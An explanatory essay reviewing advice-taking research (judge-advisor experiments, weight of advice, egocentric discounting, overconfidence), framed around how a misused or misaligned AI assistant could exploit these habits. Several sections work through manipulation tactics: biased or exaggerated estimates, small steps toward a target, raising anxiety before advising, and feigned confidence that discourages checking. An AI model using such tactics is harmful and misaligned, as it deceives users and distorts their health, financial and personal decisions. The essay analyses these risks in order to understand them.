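# How AI advisors could exploit the way people take advice

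## How advice-taking is measured, and how an AI advisor could work against its user

Research on advice-taking, a topic in the psychology of judgement, examines whether people ignore someone else's opinion, adopt it or settle somewhere in between, and whether they end up more accurate. Psychologists have run experiments on this for decades, first with human advisors and more recently with computer models and chatbots. The results show fairly regular tendencies, which an advisor with aims of its own could use against the person who asked. This matters because many people now take advice from AI assistants whose aims they cannot inspect.

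### AI assistants as advisors

Most of these assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers train the model further by rewarding the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer, until it can hold a conversation and answer questions on almost any subject. A business that builds a product on such a model can place its own written instructions before every conversation, and users normally do not see these instructions.

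ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with ChatGPT product lead Adam Fry, reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports from OpenAI's data that practical advice is now the largest category of requests, at 28.1%. David Deming, a Harvard economist who worked on an earlier OpenAI usage study, described this broad category to Marketplace (2025) as personally tailored advice and instructions. It includes requests for a workout. In American work use, decisions account for 21.6% of requests, and requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, according to *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026).

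A narrower definition gives a much smaller share. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives. These made up about 6% of some 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Of the guidance conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

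Surveys can include people regardless of which assistant they use. In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots and 24% did so daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026); 20% had used them for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. In a June Pew survey that asked about health in more detail, a quarter of adults used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). If a chatbot wrongly advises against seeing a doctor, the user may miss the second opinion that would have corrected it. Some users told Claude that they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

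All of these figures measure exposure. Anthropic concedes that researchers cannot tell from a transcript whether the assistant changed anyone's mind. They also have to know what the person thought beforehand.

### The judge-advisor experiment

The standard way to study how people take advice goes back to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). One participant, the judge, receives advice from an advisor, which may be a person or an AI system. The advice can be an estimate, a recommendation or an argument, and only the judge makes the final decision.

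*Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) describes a typical version. Students sat at separate computers and estimated the airline distance in kilometres between pairs of European capitals, with no time limit. The judge entered a first estimate for each pair and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. The judge then saw an earlier participant's estimate and gave a final estimate and a new confidence rating. One group kept the same advisor for all 20 distances, while another got a new, randomly drawn advisor each time. A control group also answered every question twice but received no advice, so the researchers could separate the effect of advice from that of thinking again.

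Distances between cities make useful questions for studying advice-taking. Few people know the answers, but nearly everybody can guess, so the judge starts with an opinion and some doubt about it. Each question has a correct answer against which the researcher can score the first estimate, the advice and the final estimate. Because two people seldom give the same number, the advice usually differs from the judge's first estimate, and the researcher can see whether the judge moves toward it.

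### Weight of advice

Researchers express the judge's movement across that gap as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the judge first says 100, the advisor says 160 and the judge settles on 124. The gap is 60 and the judge has moved 24, so the weight is 24/60, or 0.4. The weight is 0 for a judge who ignores the advice, 1 for one who adopts it, and 0.5 for one who averages the two estimates. In experiments, the average weight is usually below 0.5.

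The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because the gap is then zero, and it can give misleadingly large weights when the two are close. A judge who starts at 100, hears 102 and ends at 105 gets a weight of 2.5, but that doesn't mean the advice was two and a half times as persuasive as advice adopted in full. A judge who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with human and AI advisors, handled these cases in a common way. It left out rounds in which the advice was within five units of the first estimate, then set any remaining weight below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. This is reasonable, but it gives judges who moved away from the advice the same weight as judges who ignored it.

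An average weight can also conceal different behaviour. The mean is 0.4 if every judge moves 40% of the way towards the advice, but also if 40% of judges adopt the advice outright and the rest disregard it. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) cites experiments in which judges picked either their own estimate or the advisor's in close to half of all cases. For someone trying to steer many users, shifting everyone slightly is quite a different result from converting a minority completely.

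Finally, the weight a person gives to advice doesn't show whether they relied on it too much or too little. A weight of 0.4 is too low for an excellent advisor and too high for a dishonest one. Psychologists call it overreliance when people follow advice more than its accuracy justifies, so identifying overreliance requires knowing how accurate the advice was.

### Choices, confidence and conversations

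Many decisions, such as whether to see a doctor or stay at home, have no scale on which to measure how far advice shifts an answer. When there are only two options, advice that matches a person's first answer reveals almost nothing about influence. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) tested this on ten students, and none of them changed an answer that the advice had confirmed. In its main experiment, participants saw advice only when it contradicted their first answer.

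For choices, researchers therefore count switches. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the two usual measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the judge switched to the advisor's answer. If a judge initially agrees with the advisor on 12 of 20 questions and switches on six of the other eight, the agreement fraction is 18/20, or 0.9, but 12 of those 18 matches were there before the advice was given. The switch fraction, 6/8 or 0.75, is a better measure of influence because it leaves those 12 out.

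Neither fraction distinguishes good advice from bad. Another measure, relative self-reliance, covers only cases in which the judge was initially right and the advice was wrong, and is the share of those cases in which the judge kept the original opinion. Its complement, the rate at which wrong advice overturns a correct opinion, comes closest to a hostile advisor's success rate.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that took correctness into account when measuring reliance on AI. Twenty of them collected a first answer before showing the advice, and 20 recruited novices, often for tasks unlike anything the participants did in their own lives. Both choices produce clean data, but they also make the experiments unlike ordinary use, where people often ask an assistant before forming any view.

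Eight of the 22 experiments also recorded confidence, which matters because an advisor's agreement can do harm without changing a person's answer. If a man believes his chest pain is indigestion and his assistant agrees, he has not switched answers and his weight of advice is undefined, but he may be surer than before and less inclined to have the pain checked. Comparing confidence before and after the advice can detect this effect. Comparing confidence with accuracy shows whether the judge remains well calibrated, meaning that their stated certainty matches how often they are right.

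Advice-taking is harder to measure in conversation. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that the older measures assume a single recommendation given at one moment, whereas a chatbot's influence builds up over many turns and affects how the user frames the problem. A user may accept an assistant's argument and reject its recommendation, or the reverse, and it is unclear which counts as reliance. They suggest tracking users' positions turn by turn, observing whether people check sources, and following up on outcomes days or weeks later. Another difficulty is that users routinely tell an assistant what they think before it answers, whereas the advisor in the classic experiment forms an estimate without seeing the judge's.

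One large trial tracked whether people acted on an AI's advice in their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice. Even among people who had rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had.

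In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following advice, so the difference of about 16 percentage points is a more cautious measure of what the advice sessions added than the headline figure. The researchers did not ask participants what they had decided beforehand, and some may have already intended to do what the assistant advised. Nearly all the advice was harmless, and a filter blocked the rare exceptions. The trial is good evidence that people act on an assistant's recommendations, including on serious matters, but it did not test whether they would notice bad advice.

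### Trust and reliance

Measuring reliance takes more than asking people whether they trust AI, because trust is an attitude towards an advisor, whereas reliance is acting on its advice, and a person can have either without the other. Raees and Papangelis note that people may have to rely on a system they distrust, and may express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that saving time or effort can be reason enough to rely on an answer. In the Pew Research Center survey, American adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI, yet 48% of them expect it to harm society, a larger share than in any older group. That opinion is about AI in general rather than a given answer, but it illustrates that a wary attitude may do little to restrain use.

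An advisor bent on exploiting people needs only their reliance. Polls that find widespread distrust of AI are therefore weak reassurance.

### Why following advice is sensible, and how it can go wrong

None of this makes advice-taking a weakness. Bednarik and Schultze work out how much weight a judge should give to advice if both estimates are independent and scatter around the true value. The answer depends on each party's error variance, the average squared distance from the truth:

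best weight on advice = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + advisor's error variance)

If the judge and the advisor are equally accurate, the judge should give their estimates equal weight. If the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, the advice should get a weight of 0.75. The best weight is never zero, because independent errors partly cancel and even a somewhat worse advisor adds information. Giving both estimates equal weight improves on the judge's own estimate as long as the advisor's error variance is less than three times the judge's. A person who refused all advice would lose these gains.

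The calculation assumes an advisor whose errors fall on either side of the truth. If the advisor instead adds a constant bias in one direction, the judge's final estimate shifts, on average, by the weight of advice times the bias. At a weight of 0.4, overstating a figure by 60 raises the final estimate by 24. If judge and advisor are otherwise equally good and the judge averages the two estimates, the advice makes the judge less accurate overall only when the bias exceeds about 1.4 times the typical size of the judge's own error (the square root of the variance). Below that point, the judge's estimates become more accurate overall but are biased in the advisor's direction, so a user who checks only overall accuracy would find that the assistant helps.

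The effect may outlast the conversation. In experiments by Schultze and colleagues, judges made better first estimates on new questions after receiving good advice on earlier ones. The researchers also note that a judge who stays with one poor advisor may absorb that advisor's tendencies.

Exploitation means turning a generally useful habit against the person who has it, which is different from making mistakes. An unreliable assistant's mistakes serve no one's purpose, and a user who learns how often it errs can adjust. A misaligned assistant pursues something other than what its users and developers intend, as a result of its training. An assistant that has learned to win approval, when its developers wanted it to inform, is misaligned even without anything like malice. A misused assistant follows the instructions of a company, campaign or other party that wants to steer users for its own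 benefit, for example by recommending the product with the highest margin.

A user cannot tell from a single answer whether an assistant is being misused or is misaligned, yet the two problems call for different remedies. If it is being misused, somebody wrote its instructions, and a regulator can require that person to disclose them. If it is misaligned, there may be no such person, and the developer may be as mistaken about the system as the user is. Experiments in which researchers instruct an assistant to mislead participants reproduce misuse quite directly. They also indicate how people would respond to a misaligned advisor, but only studies of the models themselves can show how likely training is to produce one.

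## How people weigh advice against an opinion they already hold

Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004) gives a sample question in which a judge dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and an advisor dates it to 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so a judge who split the difference would be off by less than two years, but most judges don't do this. When 30 students answered 15 such questions, with a bonus for accuracy, they gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, where 0.5 would mean splitting the difference. The advisors were also students, and the judges had no reason to think them worse at dating events than themselves.

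People tend to give advice less weight, relative to their own opinion, than its accuracy deserves. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. It makes people's judgments less accurate than they could be when the advisor is honest, but it can protect them from being misled when the advisor has an agenda.

### What changes the weight

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own opinion towards the advice. The description of the advisor mattered most. People moved 32% of the way when the description suggested low-quality advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high-quality advice (for example, "expert").

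The evidence for a gap between low and neutral is weak. The gap was only just significant in the main analysis, and Bailey and colleagues treat the two groups as equal in their discussion. They also found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the published record. Adjusting for this lowered the three figures to about 29%, 36% and 41%.

Age, gender and the individualism of a country's culture did not predict how much weight people gave advice. The age result is weak evidence about older people, because only one sample consisted of them. Its members, aged 72 on average, gave advice about rents a weight of 0.58, compared with 0.43 among students doing the same task. Bailey and colleagues also conclude that judges responded to how good the advice seemed, not how good it was. The evidence for this is weak, because they could establish the accuracy of the advice for only 35% of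 the results and left accuracy out of their combined analysis.

When people knew little about the advisor, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as sales forecasts or ratings of doctors. Many of the questions people ask an AI assistant about their careers or relationships are subjective or uncertain, and a slanted answer to these is harder to catch because there is no correct figure to compare it with.

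### Ignoring, compromising and adopting

The average of 0.39 covers quite different responses. In the experiments by Soll and Larrick that Bednarik and Schultze cite, judges picked one of the two estimates about half the time, took a straight average in only about 20% of cases, and mixed the two unequally in the rest.

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) treats advice-taking as two steps. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only someone who compromises then decides how far to move. Separating the steps lets researchers tell whether, for example, labelling the adviser an expert makes more people listen or makes the same people move further. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most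 common response overall, and outright adoption was fairly rare. Responses varied widely across studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

People often keep their first answer even after seeing estimates from several advisors. Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007), in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, had 170 students date historical events and then showed them other students' estimates. Participants left 38% of their answers unchanged after seeing two estimates, 39% after four and 40% after eight, although fewer than 5% of their first answers were right.

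The average weight on advice can therefore be low even when the advice strongly influences most people. If 40% of judges ignored the advice and the average weight was 0.39, the other 60% would have moved about two-thirds of the way toward it, on average.

### When discounting protects the judge

Whether 0.39 is too low depends on the advisor. Bednarik and Schultze's formula for the best weight follows from a short calculation. Let σj² be the judge's error variance and σa² the advisor's. The judge gives the advice a weight w and their own estimate the remaining 1 − w. If the two sets of errors are independent and centred on zero, the expected squared error of the final estimate is

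(1 − w)²σj² + w²σa²

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero, which means (1 − w)σj² = wσa², and so

w = σj² / (σj² + σa²)

Bednarik and Schultze leave biased advice to later work, but a constant bias is easy to add. If the advisor shifts every estimate by an amount b, the advice's expected squared error rises from σa² to σa² + b². The same steps then give

w = σj² / (σj² + σa² + b²)

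If a judge's typical error is 20 and an advisor's is 10, the best weight to give honest advice is 400/500, or 0.80. If the advisor also adds a bias of 20, the best weight falls to 400/900, or 0.44. The table gives the typical error of the final estimate (the square root of the expected squared error) for different weights.

| Weight of advice | Honest advisor | Advisor with a bias of 20 |
|---|---|---|
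| 0 (ignore) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.39 (average in experiments) | 12.8 | 15.0 |
| 0.44 | 12.0 | 14.9 |
| 0.80 | 8.9 | 18.3 |
| 1 (adopt) | 10.0 | 22.4 |

A judge who gives advice the average weight of 0.39 misses much of the benefit of the honest advisor's advice. With the biased advisor, the same judge does about as well as possible without knowing the size or direction of the bias. A judge who adopts the biased advice outright does worse than with no advice, so the average weight does not show the harm to the few people who adopt advice in full.

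Discounting advice protects a judge only if the advisor doesn't adjust to it. A bias of 20 shifts a judge who gives advice a weight of 0.80 by 16 on average. To shift a judge who gives it a weight of 0.39 by the same amount, the advisor needs a bias of about 41, which raises the judge's typical error to 20.5, slightly worse than with no advice. An advisor that expects discounting can make up for it by exaggerating, unless exaggeration leads people to give the advice even less weight.

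### Advice far from one's own view

Yaniv found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own first estimate. He suggests that people make a small correction when the gap is small, but when it is large they have to ask whether the advice or their own estimate is badly wrong. Yaniv and Milyavsky showed students four or eight estimates at once. The rule that best matched the students' behaviour was to drop the one or two estimates furthest from their own and average the rest, which the researchers call egocentric trimming. The students would have been more accurate if they had dropped the estimates furthest from the group's consensus instead.

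Egocentric trimming, in which people discard advice that is far from their own opinion, screens out wild exaggeration. But someone who starts out badly wrong will also discard the advice that could correct them. And an advisor that knows the user's opinion can keep its recommendation close enough to that opinion that the user won't discard it.

In Yaniv and Milyavsky's second experiment, a computer gave 75 people two pieces of advice on every question, one near their own first estimate and one far from it. The best predictor of a person's final answers was their own first estimate for 71% of people, the near advice for 28% and the far advice for 1%. People who knew less about history used the far advice more and gave their own opinion less weight overall (0.60, against 0.83 among the more knowledgeable).

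Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that judges gave little weight to advice that was very close to or very far from their own estimates, and most to advice in between. Himmelstein and Budescu's reanalysis of these data suggests that close advice gets less weight mainly because judges see no need to change their answer. Close advice still makes them much more confident. Hütter and Ache, in *Seeking advice* (2016), found the opposite of Yaniv's result, with distant advice getting more weight. People therefore won't reliably discount exaggerated advice just because it is far from their own opinion.

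### Hard questions and low confidence

People discount advice less when a question is hard. *Context of advice*, a chapter of Jaquiery's doctoral thesis, reviews the experiments. Gino and Moore (2007) asked participants to guess someone's weight from a photograph, and participants took more advice when the photograph was blurred. Wang and Du (2018) found the same with photographs of coins in a jar, and in their data participants' lower confidence accounted for the whole effect. When researchers made participants feel powerful, the participants became more confident and gave advice less weight.

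According to the formula for the best weight, a harder question justifies giving advice more weight only if it increases the judge's typical error by a larger factor than the advisor's. If a blurred photograph doubles both errors, the best weight stays the same.

People seem to misjudge how their own performance compares with other people's. Moore and Small (2007) point out that people know more about their own performance than about others', and so guess that others are closer to average. They therefore conclude that they are better than most on easy tasks, where they do well, and worse than most on hard tasks, even though everyone else may be struggling just as much. This would explain Bednarik and Schultze's observation that people tend to overrate advice relative to their own estimates when a task seems very difficult.

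Judges can also give weight to advice that deserves none. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) told some participants that the advice came from a random number generator. These participants should have ignored it, but they moved their estimates towards it about as much as judges did towards advice from people not labelled as experts. The researchers attributed this to anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull later estimates towards it even when it is irrelevant. Advice may therefore influence people even when they know it is worthless.

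Anxiety appears to make people less wary of advisors with a conflict of interest. In experiments by Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012), which Jaquiery also reviews, calm judges gave such advisors less weight than advisors without a conflict, but judges whom the researchers had made anxious gave both about the same weight.

An assistant working for someone other than the user could exploit these tendencies by making a question seem harder or making the user more worried before it gives advice. For example, a seller of medical tests could set up an assistant to dwell on the rare and frightening causes of a headache before recommending a test. The experiments don't show that this would work, because the researchers, not the advisor, created the difficulty and the anxiety. The finding on difficulty is fairly secure, since separate teams obtained it with different tasks. The finding on anxiety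 and conflicts of interest needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Why people discount advice

Why people discount at all matters here, because the explanations differ on when an advisor could expect the habit to weaken.

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own opinion and can only guess at the advisor's. This fits his finding that more knowledgeable judges discount advice more, since they have more reasons to draw on. In another experiment by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, judges who had to think of reasons why the advice might be right discounted it less, and those who had to think of reasons why it might be wrong discounted it more.

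People's reasons for their own estimates cannot fully explain why they favour them, however. Trouche and colleagues (2018) secretly swapped the labels, so that judges saw the advisor's number as their own first estimate and their own number as the advice. Judges still favoured the number labelled as theirs, even though any reasons they'd had supported the other one. A defender of Yaniv's account could reply that judges who had forgotten their first answer made up new reasons for the number they took to be theirs, but the label must still have come before those reasons.

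Another explanation is that people discount advice because they think too highly of their own judgement. The link between confidence and discounting supports this. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) compared this explanation with the one based on reasons and found neither adequate. According to Jaquiery's review, their participants gave advice too little weight even if their own ratings of how they compared with the advisor were taken as accurate. The participants usually averaged two estimates when neither was their own, which shows that people are able to average.

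If Yaniv is even partly right, classic experiments may overstate how much people discount a chatbot's advice. The advisors in those experiments typically gave only a number, but a chatbot can give a page of reasons, which would narrow the gap between what users know about their own view and what they know about the advice.

Trouche and colleagues, and later Jaquiery, see discounting advice as a guard against advisors who are careless, hard to understand or dishonest. In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, Jaquiery simulated a population of 1,000 agents over 100 generations to test whether such a guard could evolve. Each agent made 60 estimates, combining its own guess with another agent's advice. More accurate agents had more offspring, which inherited the weight their parent put on its own opinion. When fewer than 1% of advisors' answers were extreme and on the wrong side of the truth,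 agents evolved to put 70–80% of the weight on their own opinion, about as much as people do in many experiments.

The simulation shows only that discounting could have evolved as a defence against deception. Its agents could not recognise absurd advice or learn which advisors to avoid, and Jaquiery accepts that subtler deception would have to be more common to have the same effect. Honest advice that was about 30% noisier than the agents' own estimates produced similar discounting, so discounting need not have evolved in response to deception.

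In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery tested how people use advice from someone who might mislead them. Seventeen participants estimated the dates of events with help from two advisors that generated their advice in the same way. Jaquiery told them that one would always give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. Participants rated the honesty of each piece of advice before giving a final answer. Even when they had rated the advice honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the supposedly reliable advisor and 0.48 if it came from the suspect one. In a second experiment, with 46 other participants and groups of advisors instead of individuals, the weights were 0.55 and 0.44, and the evidence for a difference fell just short of the threshold Jaquiery had set. Both samples are small, and the 46 participants were those left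 after Jaquiery had excluded 25 others.

Watson and Morgan, in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, also found that people respond to an advisor's motives. In their two-player online game, an incentive to compete encouraged players to give dishonest advice and made advice less influential.

People evidently become more guarded when they have grounds for suspicion. But in Jaquiery's first experiment, when the supposedly reliable advisor gave an answer that was far from participants' own and they rated it honest, they moved nearly all the way to it. They seem to have taken the gap as a sign of their own error. An advisor that has won this kind of trust can exaggerate without having its advice discounted for its distance from the person's own opinion, as Yaniv's distance effect would otherwise predict.

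### Could many small steps move someone further?

An advisor that lacks such trust might try to avoid the distance effect by keeping its advice close to the user's current opinion. Suppose, hypothetically, that a user's estimate starts at 100 and the advisor wants to move it as close to 200 as it can. The user gives a weight of 0.2 to distant advice and 0.5 to advice within 20 units of their current estimate. If the advisor says 200 once, the user moves to 120. If it instead suggests a figure 20 above the user's current estimate in each of five rounds, the user moves 10 each time and ends at 150.

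That comparison is unfair because the advisor gets five attempts with one tactic and only one with the other. In the table, the advisor can repeat the large claim too. The table also includes a judge who gives distant advice almost no weight.

| Round | Small steps (weight 0.5) | Repeating 200 (weight 0.2) | Repeating 200 (weight 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 105 |
| 2 | 120 | 136 | 110 |
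| 3 | 130 | 149 | 114 |
| 4 | 140 | 159 | 119 |
| 5 | 150 | 167 | 123 |

If people give a weight of 0.2 to advice far from their own opinion, repeating the large claim shifts their opinion more than small steps do. Over five rounds, small steps work better only if that weight is below about 0.13, or if the advisor loses credibility in later rounds after making one outlandish claim. Much of the apparent power of gradual persuasion in this example comes from having more attempts.

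The calculation also makes the doubtful assumptions that the judge treats each revised estimate as a fresh opinion and keeps giving nearby advice the same weight. A judge who remembers starting at 100 may notice the drift. Very small steps may not move the judge at all, given what Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt found about very close advice. Near-agreement also makes people more confident, and confident people take less advice, so the process could stall after a round or two. But a judge who stalls at 120 would hold that estimate more firmly than the original 100.

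The experiments on distant advice by Yaniv, by Yaniv and Milyavsky, and by Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt do not test whether an advisor can lead judges in stages to an answer far from their own, because judges revised each answer only once. A direct test would give one group a single distant recommendation, give a second group the same recommendation repeatedly, and lead a third group towards the same figure in stages. It would also need to record the judges' confidence after every round and ask them at the end what they had first believed.

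## Signs of confidence and expertise

A judge who doesn't know the answer usually can't check the advice directly, but can notice how sure the advisor sounds and what expertise the advisor claims. People treat both as signs of accuracy. This works well enough when the advisor is honest, but a dishonest advisor can fake both.

### When confidence is worth listening to

If an advisor is well calibrated, the judge can use the advisor's confidence to decide which answers to give more weight. Suppose the judge's typical error is always 20, while the advisor's is 10 when the advisor feels sure and 40 otherwise. Bednarik and Schultze's formula then gives a best weight of 0.80 for the confident advice and 0.20 for the rest.

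If the advisor claims to be sure every time, a judge who believes it gives the poor advice a weight of 0.80 as well. On those questions the judge is then typically off by about 32, compared with 18 at the right weight and 20 without advice. Claiming certainty also helps an advisor steer the judge, because the same bias shifts the judge four times as far at a weight of 0.80 as at 0.20.

In Sniezek and Van Swol's *Trust, Confidence, and Expertise in a Judge-Advisor System* (2001), judges took more advice from advisors who seemed credible and confident. This was reasonable because, as Sah, Moore and MacCoun point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013), those advisors earned a reward when the judge was right, both sides knew this, and confident advice tended to be more accurate. Many professional advisors instead earn money when clients buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is right.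 They lose nothing by sounding sure unless somebody checks. Economists call such risk-free claims "cheap talk."

### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, examined whether people would favour a confident advisor who was no more accurate than a cautious one. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisors who gave the probability that each stock would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident, giving probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than the results justified. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisors judged 24 stocks and were right about the same number of stocks, yet two-thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident one.

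The students also thought the more confident advisor knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right more often. Price and Stone attribute this to the confidence heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people judge an advisor's knowledge and accuracy from their confidence. This mistake can cost an investor money even if both advisors pick equally many winners, because an investor who is told that a pick has a 95% chance of success when an honest estimate would be 70% is likely to stake too much.

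An advisor can convey confidence by giving precise numbers. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes an experiment in which 187 undergraduates judged people who gave precise answers, such as "2,611 miles", to be more confident than people who gave round ones, such as "2,600 miles". In a second experiment, 163 people guessed the prices of goods with help from an audience, and preferred to take further advice from audience members who had suggested more precise figures.

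Too much confidence can put people off. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except where the situation allowed a high degree of certainty. Psychiatric News reports that mock jurors found expert witnesses most credible when their confidence was medium and least credible when it was low. However, Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students who enjoy effortful thinking were more drawn to the overconfident advisor. Both findings about thinking style may hold, because enjoying thought and stopping to reflect are different traits.

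Honest advisors can admit uncertainty without people thinking less of their advice. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes how Gaertig and Simmons had people rate sports predictions, some of which gave a probability or a range. Participants preferred confident advisors but rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice. An advisor can therefore say confidently that a team has a 57% chance of winning, but people can't tell from the number alone whether the advisor made it up.

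### When confident advisors turn out to be wrong

Confidence can backfire if the person taking advice finds out about the advisor's errors. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues tested this with courtroom testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). According to Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of the testimony. An error did more damage to a witness who had been confident about the point, and could leave that witness looking less credible than one who had not. From later experiments with two opposing witnesses to a car accident, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people take confidence as a valid sign until they learn whether it was justified.

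People reading the testimony could easily see the error. Sah, Moore and MacCoun varied how easily people taking advice could learn of an advisor's mistakes. In their second study, 377 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of five people from head-and-shoulders photographs. The researchers invented the advisors, who had supposedly seen full-body pictures. Confident advisors claimed to be about 95% sure, and unconfident ones about 30%. Each advisor was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five.

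One group of judges were told after each photograph how far off the advisor had been, and a second group were not. A third group could buy this information in advance for one lottery ticket, and could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table gives the average weight of advice in each group.

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
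| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When judges got free feedback, the difference between the weight they gave confident and unconfident advisors was small enough to be chance. They responded to accuracy instead, giving accurate advisors a weight of 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53. Without feedback, accuracy made no difference, and judges almost fully adopted the confident advisors' figures, even when all of those figures were wrong.

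Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When judges had to pay for feedback, 53% of those with an unconfident advisor bought it at least once, compared with only 35% of those with a confident advisor. Judges who never bought feedback gave confident advisors a weight of 0.83 and unconfident ones 0.42. Among judges who did buy it, the advisor's confidence made no difference to the weight. This comparison between buyers and non-buyers is less secure than the other results because judges chose whether to buy. But an overconfident advisor seems to benefit both because people believe it more and because fewer of them discover that its confidence is unjustified.

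The judges who received no feedback were more cautious in rating advisors than in using their advice. They gave confident, accurate advisors 3.54 out of 5 for credibility, well below the 4.41 from judges who had seen such advisors get every answer right. Yet the two groups gave the advice similar weights, 0.89 and 0.84.

Advisors kept some influence even after people had seen their errors. In the first study, 184 people received free feedback on five photographs and then advice on five more. They gave the lowest credibility ratings to advisors who had been confident and wrong (2.23, compared with 2.84 for advisors who had been unconfident and wrong). But they still gave inaccurate advisors a weight of 0.54 on the later photographs, and the advisors' earlier confidence didn't significantly change that weight. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because Sah and colleagues counted movement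 away from the advice as well as towards it.

An advisor can also show confidence through its posture and voice, which is harder to hold against it later than a confident claim. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, had 444 people choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task that involved reading emotions from faces. Some participants read what each partner had said about his performance in a practice round. Others watched short videos in which the partners talked about their backgrounds, one with an expansive posture and a firm voice, the other looking down and speaking timidly. At first, 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers chose the confident partner. After everyone learned that both partners had scored below average, that share fell to 40% among the readers but only to 67% among the viewers.

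The researchers attribute the difference to plausible deniability, since the man in the video had never claimed to have done well. In another of their experiments, everyone saw the same videos of partners tapping answers on a tablet. After learning of the poor scores, 47% of those told that the partners were doing the emotion task chose the confident partner, compared with 63% of those told that the partners were rating products online.

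A text chatbot can't convey confidence through posture, but it can write long, polished answers in an even tone. Like posture, length, polish and tone aren't claims that a user could later show to be false. The 2019 experiments didn't test written style, so this parallel is a guess.

### Advisors who overstate their confidence

Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research suggesting that advisors knowingly exaggerate their confidence because they expect to benefit. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied this by letting advisors sell their advice. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes a version in which volunteers guessed people's weights from photographs over eight rounds, each time buying advice from one of four others. Buyers could see each advisor's confidence but not the estimate. The more confident advisors found more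 buyers from the start, and the advisors' answers became increasingly precise as the game went on.

This escalation disappeared when each buyer could only take or leave a single advisor's advice. The advisors were still overconfident, and their overconfidence still helped them sell. Competition increased this overconfidence, even when the advisors differed in quality.

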